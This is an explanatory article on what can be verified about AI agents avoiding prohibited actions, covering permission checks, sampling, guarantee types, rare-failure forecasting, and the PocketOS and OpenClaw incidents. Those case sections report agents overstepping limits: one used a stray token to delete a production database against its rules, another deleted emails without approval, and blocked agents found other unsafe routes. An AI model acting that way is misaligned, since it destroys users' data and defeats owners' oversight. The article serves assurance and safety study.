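# Guarantees that an AI agent will not perform a prohibited action: what can and cannot be verified

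## What it means to say that an agent cannot do something

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act over many steps. The model is a trained neural network that only turns input text into output text. Ordinary software around the model, called the framework, reads that output and carries out the actions specified in it, such as opening a file or sending a payment. People now give agents access to their code, their inboxes and their customers' accounts, and many want an assurance that the agent cannot delete data, move money or write to strangers. "Cannot" has at least four meanings here, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

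### From a request to a deleted file

OpenAI's programming guide *Function calling* describes a basic cycle of five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The application runs code with those arguments, sends the result back, and receives either a final answer or another call. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same loop for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which can chain dozens of calls in a complex task.

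Suppose an office manager asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive. The framework combines the request, its standing instructions and the list of tools, including `delete_file`, into one text for the model. The model first requests a listing of the drive, and the framework returns the file names and sizes. The model then outputs a call to `delete_file` with the path `/shared/accounts-2024.xlsx`. Nothing has happened to the file yet. The framework reads the call, checks it against any rules the owner has set, and runs the delete command. The operating system then removes the file. The model receives a line of text confirming the deletion, then reports to the manager or requests the next deletion.

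Somebody could have stopped this at several points:

1. Before the model ran. The developer could have left `delete_file` off the list, or built a version that accepts only a fixed menu of temporary files. OpenAI advises developers to design tools so that invalid requests are impossible to express.
2. In the model. Its training or its instructions could have led it to request something else.
3. In the framework, between the request and its execution. This is the action boundary. Anthropic documents six checks that Claude Code makes there, in order: the developer's own code ("hooks"), deny rules, ask rules, the general permission mode, allow rules, and last a callback to the application for a decision. A matching deny rule holds even in the mode that otherwise approves almost everything.
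4. At a person, if the application puts the question to one.
5. Below the framework. The operating system could have refused, because the account under which the agent runs has no right to delete that file.

When Claude Code denies a call, the model receives a rejection message and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. An agent blocked from deleting a spreadsheet to free space, for example, could overwrite it with a blank one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites an experiment in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. That result comes from a single study and may not apply elsewhere. The position of the check matters a good deal because,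 according to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), it determines which operations the check can detect and which effects it can block.

### Why the output is a matter of probability

The second stopping point, the model, behaves differently from the rest. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

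$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Software then usually draws the next token at random in these proportions. The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the draw favours the top scores.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give an example of this in *The Token Not Taken*, using a toy customer-service agent that chooses among four tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. At a temperature of 1, scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 give probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The agent therefore denies the request in about two runs out of a hundred, even though its situation is the same each time. A tester who ran it fifty times would have a 38% chance of never seeing a denial. Halving the temperature lowers the probability of a denial to about 0.001, and doubling the temperature raises it to 0.079.

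The exponential in the formula is never zero, so every token has some probability, and so does every sequence of tokens, including one that spells out an unwanted tool call. Many systems do remove unlikely tokens before sampling. "Top-k" sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and "top-p" sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. But this doesn't ban any action, because the system decides which tokens to remove at every step, using the scores in that context. A token removed in one context can be the most probable one after the agent has read a different email.

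Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, because the software then always takes the most probable token, but it does not make a service repeatable. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent one model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers can differ because servers process requests in batches whose size depends on traffic, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. With routines that fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. Users may also be unable to set the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists it among the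 parameters that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. Even perfect repeatability would only establish what the model does with one exact text, and an agent at work rarely receives the same text twice.

### Four claims in one word

Someone who says that an agent cannot delete files may mean only that they told it not to. The evidence for this is the instruction and a log showing that it reached the model. Claude Code reads such instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, and Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* says that the model treats them as "context, not enforced configuration". The model follows long files less reliably, and if two rules contradict each other, it may pick one arbitrarily. An instruction makes a prohibited action less likely, perhaps much less likely, but the agent can still take it. An agent broke a written rule when it deleted the database of the company PocketOS.

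Or they may mean that the agent has never done so in tests. A reader would then want to know how many runs there were, which requests and tools they used, and which version of the model was tested. "Never in testing" is very weak evidence without the number of runs, as the fifty trials of the customer-service agent show. With that number, one can calculate an upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at a stated level of confidence. The bound applies only to conditions like those tested.

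A third claim is that the model lacks the skill, so it would fail even if it tried. Developers make this claim about hard tasks, such as breaking into a well-defended network, but it would be false of deleting a file, which is routine for a coding agent. The claim appears in safety cases, which are structured written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The part of a safety case that rests on missing skill is called an inability argument. A low score on an ordinary test is not enough to support one, because the model may have had poor tools or prompts, or may not have been doing its best. The evidence has to come from people who tried hard to get the strongest performance out of the model and still saw it fail. That evidence also goes out of date, since a new model or a better tool can supply the missing skill.

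The last claim is that something blocks the action whatever the model requests. The evidence for this claim concerns ordinary software, and as long as that software works correctly, the model's intentions and abilities don't matter. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a design in which the model proposes an action in a fixed vocabulary, a checker that is not itself a language model decides whether to allow it, and a separate component executes it. If the checker is correct and deterministic, and every action passes through it, no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that the checker denies. Security engineers have long called such a checker a reference monitor, an idea that *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) takes from work by Anderson in 1972. Most of the difficulty is in ensuring that every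 action passes through the checker. This condition is usually called complete mediation, and it means that every outside effect the agent can have goes through the action boundary.

Some products fall between these claims. In Claude Code's "auto" mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews shell commands and network requests before they run. People often say that it blocks actions, and the evidence for this is a record of tests, because its verdict is also the output of a trained network. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) compares ways to decide whether a tool call runs, and groups learned monitors with prompts, separately from written policy rules, which seems right.

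### How much a guarantee covers

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, a paper that proves properties of a small agent framework called PocketFlow, order guarantees by the set of situations each one covers. An empirical guarantee covers the inputs that someone tested. A distributional guarantee covers a stated distribution of inputs. A universal guarantee covers every action the model could possibly output. Each set normally contains the one before:

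$$\mathcal{S}(\text{Empirical}) \subseteq \mathcal{S}(\text{Distributional}) \subseteq \mathcal{S}(\text{Universal})$$

For the shared drive, the empirical version might be that the agent deleted no accounts in 10,000 test requests. The distributional version might be that fewer than one request in a thousand will lead to such a deletion, provided that future requests come from the same mix as the office's past traffic. The universal version would be a proof that the framework issues no delete command for a path outside the temporary folder, whatever text the model produces.

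The second and third meanings differ in practice when there is an adversary. Someone who plants a malicious instruction in a document chooses an input that works, rather than drawing one from the office's past traffic. A rate estimated over ordinary requests gives no protection against that person, while a proof over all outputs already covers whatever the planted text makes the model do.

Moon and Varshney hold that no method acting on the model itself provides a universal guarantee. They class adversarial testing and the monitoring of a model's written reasoning as empirical, and training methods as distributional at best. This ranking is useful only for comparing guarantees about the same property. A universal proof about file paths gives the office manager no evidence that the agent's report of what it deleted is true, and even a modest set of tests would be better evidence of that. Moon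 and Varshney leave truthfulness outside the scope of their method.

### Guaranteed relative to what

Even a universal guarantee covers only what its specification says. A specification is a precise statement of the property to prove or test. "Do not delete anything important" cannot serve as one, because software has no way to check importance. Software can check "No delete call with a path outside `/shared/temp`", but that rule still permits the agent to blank the accounts file by overwriting it. Part of what the owner wants is lost when it is turned into something a machine can check, and automating the translation has not helped much so far. Dantas and colleagues, who call specification the bottleneck of the field, report one benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

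Two papers on agents state the limits of their own guarantees. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) proves, for a protocol that governs software-development agents, that validation comes before every execution. It also notes that the theorem does not make the declared policy sensible, and that the limit on which tools an agent can use fails if the agent can reach tools by another path. *What Can Be Enforced* (2026) uses "certified" to mean enforcement relative to fixed tests of what counts as a violation, or a bound on risk under stated statistical assumptions, "not universal semantic safety".

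The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to hold in practice but that nobody has proved. For the operating-system kernel seL4, for example, the developers carried out machine-checked proofs about its code and wrote down what the proofs leave out. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes the assembly code, hardware that works as advertised, and about 1,200 lines of startup code. The project's overview of the proofs adds that users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties don't cover. For an agent on a shared drive, the list would have to include the policy, the code that passes the model's requests to the checker, and the operating system. Such a list is useful even when it is long, because an engineer can inspect each item.

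Claims about agents are easier to compare if one asks the same four questions about each. What exactly is the claim? What evidence supports it? What assumptions does it rest on? What could make it false?

Suppose a developer adds the deny rule `Edit(//secrets/**)` to Claude Code and tells a client that the agent cannot write to the folder `/secrets`. This means that something blocks every such write, whatever the model requests. According to Anthropic's documentation, the rule blocks writes by the agent's file tools and by shell commands that redirect text into a file. The developer's claim therefore assumes that the agent can write only in ways the rule covers. That assumption is false, according to the same documentation, because a script that the agent runs can open files itself and write under `/secrets`. Blocking those writes requires enforcement by the operating system, and the claim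 then depends on whether someone has configured that enforcement correctly.

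## A written rule that did not hold: the PocketOS database deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use to run their reservations, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent working for the company deleted its live database, despite written rules meant to prevent such actions. The agent was Cursor, a widely used programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the facts come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long post on X by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the next day. He wrote it as an angry customer, before he knew whether anyone could recover the data, and the cloud provider Railway has since contradicted him on some points.

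### Nine seconds and thirty hours

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers test changes before releasing them to customers. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a key or password was not the one the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. By Crane's account, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of disk storage, at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

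To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that a program sends with a request to prove it has permission. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that he had no idea it could do more. The agent then used `curl`, a standard program for sending web requests, to send Railway a single request containing the operation `volumeDelete` and a volume's identifier. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the production volume, which held the live data, along with the backups stored in it. The deletion took nine seconds.

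The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect their cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Some accounts describe a 30-hour outage, including the OECD's AI-generated summary, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. In Crane's post, 30 hours is the time since the deletion, and Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps in their data, so the complete outage was shorter, though Crane does not say how long it lasted.

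The reported date also varies. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. Crane writes that the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon and that 23 April was the day before, which makes the date 24 April. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also give 24 April.

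Railway recovered the data that weekend. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team did so 30 minutes after he and Crane connected, and Crane gives the same figure (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Accounts differ on how much came back. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the customer was back up "with all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports a recovery "apparently in full", while The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap remained. That gap probably existed only earlier, when PocketOS was running on its old backup. Crane had every reason to complain about missing data, but his messages announcing the recovery, as quoted by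 Leib and Tom's Hardware, mention none. However, only Railway has said that everything came back.

Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time it reported the recovery. ABC News asked both companies for comment and Live Science asked Anthropic, but neither outlet reported a reply.

### What the rules covered

Crane asked the agent why it had done this and published its answer as a confession. The agent began by quoting one of its rules, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", and then said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging and had not checked. It also wrote, "I violated every principle I was given".

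The other rule in the answer is more specific: "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Git is a program developers use to track versions of their code, and the rule gives two examples, a forced push and a hard reset, both of which can discard work. The deletion was a web request to a cloud provider and did not involve git, so the rule, read literally, did not cover it.

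The purpose of the rule against forced pushes and hard resets plainly covered the deletion. The agent said as much in its answer, calling the deletion of a database volume far worse than a forced push. A human employee would hardly need this explained, but a software filter that blocked forced pushes and hard resets would have let the request through. The rule against guessing is broad enough to cover the deletion, but a filter could not enforce it because no filter can detect whether an agent is guessing.

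Readers have the wording of the rules only from the agent's answer. Crane writes that those rules are "consistent with" Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own project rules, but he reproduces neither.

Part of the confession can be checked, because a session log would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation before it sent the request. The log could not show that the agent "guessed", and Live Science cautions that models produce such text from patterns and may try to appease the user. Experiments are needed to test whether such an explanation states the real cause, and Crane's exchange with the agent does not settle it.

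### Four layers

PocketOS had, or could have had, four protections against this deletion: the instruction, a limit on what the token could do, a confirmation step, and backups stored elsewhere.

Opening the file beforehand would have confirmed that the instruction was there, but not how reliably the model would follow it, and the published test results were mixed. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, its report on tests of the model, describes more than a hundred coding scenarios, some of which involved wiping data volumes. The model was more consistently cautious in these than its predecessor. In another set of tests, the model operated a computer through its graphical interface on a task the testers had made impossible. It often used unapproved workarounds and, unlike earlier models, did so even when its instructions discouraged them. But it was slightly less likely than its predecessor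 to take the worst shortcuts the testers had planted, such as grabbing credentials to get past a login. Anthropic had also noted "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use, in a report quoted by NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. A broken credential in the middle of a coding task resembles both sets of tests in some ways, and a confident prediction based on either would have been unreliable.

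Crane and Railway disagree most about the token's permissions. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything, and that customers cannot limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed. A token could cover a whole account, one workspace, or a single environment within one project, and PocketOS's covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

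A token confined to staging could not have affected production. But PocketOS needed this one to manage domains, presumably on the live system, and none of the three kinds of token that Abdelwahab lists is limited to a single operation such as changing a domain. A token for the production environment alone might still have been able to delete the production volume, so Crane's complaint still partly holds despite the correction. PocketOS could have checked this layer in advance by looking up each token's scope and searching its files for stored copies, or by trying the domain token on a harmless request unrelated to domains.

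Railway's API, its interface for programs, had no confirmation step, but its dashboard, the interface for people, had several protections. Abdelwahab's earlier Railway post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explains that a user making a destructive change in the dashboard had to be an administrator and pass two-factor authentication if it was set up, and then had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. A code sample in the post contains a branch that deletes immediately when the request does not ask for a delay. A customer could have checked whether the API deleted volumes immediately by creating an empty volume and deleting it through the API. The database deletion was a failure of complete mediation, since the safeguards applied only to the dashboard and the agent used the API.

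When Crane first alerted Cooper, Cooper replied that this should not be possible and added, "We have evals for this." Evals are tests of how an AI system behaves. Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own agent. If Cooper meant those, they tested a different agent from the one that sent the request.

Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. An agent with a suitable token can still request a deletion, but the owner has two days to notice and undo it. Abdelwahab concludes that the issue "can’t happen moving forward", which is true only if no other route still deletes immediately. He also says that the fixed list of tools in Railway's connection for outside agents makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". The list restricts only what an agent can do through that connection, so an agent could still find a token on the disk and send its own request, as this one did.

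Cursor could also have required confirmation before the command left PocketOS's computer. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can stop destructive commands, and he lists them among the failures. He does not say whether the agent needed a person's approval to run shell commands. If it did not, a setting that required approval would have shown someone the word `volumeDelete` before the command ran, and a written policy against that operation, enforced at the same point, would have blocked the call.

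Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", though he calls it buried. Anyone who read it would have known that these backups gave no protection if the volume was deleted, and a practice restore from anywhere else would have turned up the three-month-old copy. PocketOS got its data back from offsite "disaster backups" that Railway keeps for events such as a fire or a hardware failure. Crane does not seem to have known about them, and after 30 hours Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Abdelwahab says this was because the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the interface.

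### The model or the infrastructure

In his statement to ABC News, Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI". Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and defers the question of the model's responsibility. Each man has an interest in his version, because Cooper's company built the API, and Crane's company left a powerful token in a file and had no recent backup of its own elsewhere.

Railway would have deleted the volume just as quickly if an employee had sent the same request by mistake, since, as Abdelwahab notes, the API treated the agent's request like one from any script. This supports blaming the infrastructure. But an employee with a login problem in a test system would rarely search unrelated files for a key and then use it to delete a disk. That behaviour was a failure of the model, and better infrastructure would not have corrected it.

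Both readings are therefore correct but incomplete, and they are not equally useful to someone seeking an assurance in advance. Before the incident, PocketOS could have checked what its token allowed, whether the API required confirmation and where the backups were, but it had no comparable way to check whether the model would stop and ask that Friday. The incident also doesn't show how often Opus 4.6 would act this way, because nobody knows how many agents met a similar mismatch and stopped. Similar accidents have continued with other tools. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files. Crane concludes that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing", and the evidence supports him on this point.

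### An instruction that dropped out: OpenClaw

The PocketOS agent apparently still had access to its rules. Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, had a different problem in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an agent that manages email and calendars. She asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and told it, "don’t action until I tell you to" (Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). It began deleting messages anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*).

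The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the framework shortens the earlier part of a long session to make room for more text, and her instruction was lost in the process. She was not certain this was the whole cause. She had previously removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

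The agent's account does not fit Yue's very well. When she asked whether it remembered being told to wait for approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. But her question had just repeated the instruction, so the reply is poor evidence that the agent still had the instruction while it was deleting. Sources also differ on the damage. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails, whereas the agent's reply and the press reports refer to hundreds of messages it had already trashed or archived.

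The agent apologised and told Yue that it had saved her requirement to its memory as a hard rule. That rule is another instruction, and it may fail as the first one did. The task required only permission to read the mail, so the agent could still have made its suggestions from an account that could not move or delete messages. Yue could have tested that restriction on a single email before she connected the inbox.

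## What a clean test record shows: forecasting rare behaviour

Summer Yue's email agent worked for weeks on a small test inbox before it deleted mail from her real one. Developers often cite a similar record as evidence, saying that their agent has run thousands of times and has never taken the prohibited action. A short calculation from such a record gives an upper limit on how often the agent is likely to take the action in future.

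### The bound after n clean runs

Suppose an agent takes a prohibited action in a fraction $p$ of its runs, and that the runs are independent, so the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that $n$ runs all come out clean is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

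The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Clean runs | Highest rate still compatible | Violations a day at that rate, in 100,000 daily runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 5,800 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 990 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1 |

A company that tests its agent 3,000 times without a violation and then runs it 100,000 times a day could still see about 100 violations a day. Bounding the violation rate at one in a million takes about three million clean runs. An experiment with 122 runs, such as the UK AI Security Institute's, cannot bound the rate below 2.4%.

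The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one in twenty tests of 3,000 runs would come out clean. A single violation raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7. The count starts again if the developer changes the agent to prevent a repeat or switches to a newer model, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

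To show that fewer than one violation is likely in the next $N$ runs, a tester needs about $3N$ clean runs, so the test has to be larger than the deployment. An agent that runs 100,000 times a day completes 36.5 million runs in a year, and a test covering that year would need about 110 million clean runs.

### The same problem in aircraft software

The same problem arises in flight software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that statistical testing cannot establish the failure rates that life-critical systems need. Civil aviation standards commonly require that a catastrophic failure occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the formula above, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one test rig.

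Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. The first is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the pace at which testers find and fix faults, but these also needed too much testing. The second is to run several separately written programs side by side, so that the system still works if one fails. Calculating the system's reliability then depends on the programs failing independently, and Butler and Finelli concluded that quantifying it was just as infeasible.

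Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what an engineer should believe after a clean record. Take an engineer who begins with no view at all about the failure rate and treats every value of $p$ as equally likely. After $n$ clean runs, the probability that the next $n$ are also clean is

$$\frac{n+1}{2n+1} \approx \frac{1}{2}$$

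A record of 3,000 clean runs justifies only 50% confidence that the next 3,000 will also be clean. A stronger conclusion requires other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply the dependability tradition to AI and hold that testing alone is not enough for assurance.

The argument is somewhat weaker for agents than for aircraft, because a developer can run thousands of copies of an agent at once in a simulated environment. At ten cents a run, three million runs cost $300,000, which a large company can afford. Such a company could therefore establish a bound of one in a million for short tasks, but it could not establish the bound of nearly one in a billion that a popular service could need.

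### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail record leaves out how close each run came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that missing information to predict failures that no test run has shown. Their basic quantity is the elicitation probability of an input $x$, which is the chance that one sampled output $o$ shows the unwanted behaviour $B$:

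$$p_{\text{elicit}}(x) = \Pr_{o \sim \text{model}(x)}\left[B(o) = 1\right]$$

A request that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001. A test that tried the request once would nearly always end in a refusal.

In a large deployment much of the risk comes from the few inputs with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the highest value tends to rise as more inputs arrive. The method estimates how fast it rises:

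1. Measure the elicitation probability of every input in a test set.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and compare each with the share $S$ of inputs that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that for many distributions $\log S$ is close to a straight line, $a\psi + b$, at the top end.
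4. Extend the line to the point where only one input in $n$ scores higher. That score is $-(\log n + b)/a$, and reversing step 2 turns it back into a probability.

Suppose that in a test set of 1,000 inputs, the one-in-100 input has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the one-in-1,000 input has $10^{-4}$. On this scale, a straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds. The one-in-10,000 input should have a probability of about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, and the one-in-100,000 input about $10^{-1.8}$, or 1.7%. A tester who tried each of the 1,000 inputs once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

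Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. From test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests, the researchers forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them. Most experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because a single pass through the model gives that probability exactly.

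The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives 86%, which is the figure for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

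The direction of the errors matters more for safety than their size, because a forecast that is too low can falsely reassure a developer. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, though some of its underestimates were small.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one output in the whole deployment shows the behaviour:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - p_{\text{elicit}}(x_i)\right)$$

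The probability that at least one input triggers the prohibited behaviour can be high even when the probability for each input is low. If each of 100,000 inputs has a one in 100,000 chance of triggering it, the overall probability is 63%. Forecasts of this overall probability were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude when the test set had 1,000 requests.

In the experiment closest to an agent's situation, the model chose between two actions. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions that cast the model as an assistant in sales, medicine and other fields, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. In Anthropic's example, the model chooses between creating new policies and analysing existing ones. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average,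 against 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was much smaller in the cases a developer would care about most, where no test instruction had made the bad answer the likelier one. There the error was 0.14 against 0.18. The model answered questions without making tool calls, so these results are weak evidence about what an agent would do with a real `delete_file` tool.

When an agent works over many steps, a tester can't read the probability of a deletion from a single pass and has to run the whole task many times for each input. Jones and colleagues tried repeated sampling on a smaller scale, with Claude 3.5 Haiku and usually 100 outputs per request. Their forecasts were fairly accurate. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5.

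These deployments were at most a thousand times larger than their test sets, and test and deployment inputs always came from the same source. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold for billions of queries, but they have not checked because that would require running billions of queries.

### When the forecast is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors come from. Part of the error is noise that affects every model in the same way and usually pushes the forecast up. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 test inputs as roughly a one-in-1,000 input, but on the logarithmic scale it is rarer than that on average. Risk therefore appears to rise faster with rarity than it does, and the extended line is too high. The curve of the top scores can also bend away from a straight line, which can push the forecast in either direction.

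The dangerous error is a forecast that is far too low. This can happen when the deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, because the line then describes only the common kind. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

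They designed that case to make the forecast fail, but it also failed on real messages. On prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, they forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one split of the prompts into test and deployment sets, which they chose to show a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set.

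An earlier abstract of what appears to be the same work, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, calls the usual tendency to over-predict "the safety-favorable direction". The later paper says that over-prediction is not a reliable safety margin, because its size depends on the test set, the size of the deployment and the shape of the model's tail. The later view is better because a developer can't tell from the test scores whether a rare kind of input is missing, and so can't tell whether the forecast is too high or too low.

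A better forecasting formula would not solve this. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, a model's behaviour on common inputs may reveal little about its behaviour on rare ones, and in that case no method can forecast the rare cases from the common ones alone. The PocketOS deletion required a broken credential and a powerful token in an unrelated file. A test set of coding tasks without stray tokens might have produced low scores that fit a straight line, but that line could not have been used to forecast the deletion.

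The researchers propose fine-tuning the model, which means training it further, so that its worst scores fall where the forecast puts them. In the password game and in a simple navigation task where a few of the maps contain traps, this cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 60 and 14 respectively. Training against a score can make the score less reliable, since a model might learn to leak the password later in its reply, in text the score does not cover. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and training still needs examples of the rare inputs, so the method does not help with a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

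### Estimating a rare failure with fewer runs

Jones and colleagues forecast failures across inputs. Other researchers have estimated the probability of failure on one fixed input, which a tester cannot measure by trying each input once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests with no tricks to get around refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B always took its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, which did best, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automatic judge marked more than three million answers per model, so even a tiny rate of false alarms would raise these numbers somewhat.

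Ten thousand samples for every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They built a less safe version of each model by shifting its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sampled from that version, where harmful answers are common, and gave each answer a weight according to how much less likely it was in the original model:

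$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(o_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(o_i)}\, h(o_i)$$

Here $h(o_i)$ is 1 if answer $o_i$ is harmful and 0 if it isn't. An answer that the unsafe version is a thousand times as likely to produce as the original model gets a weight of one thousandth. This method needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful answer.

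Pernice and Aranguri report a larger reduction in test runs in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026). They blended the next-token scores of a model, Qwen 3 4B, with those of a copy whose tendency to refuse had been removed. They measured how often various blends complied with harmful requests, and found that the logarithm of the rate fell roughly in a straight line as the blend approached the original model. They extended the line to estimate the original's rate. They then tested whether the method could pick out, among requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row, those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. The method did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs. This shows that it ranks requests well, which is easier than estimating each rate accurately.

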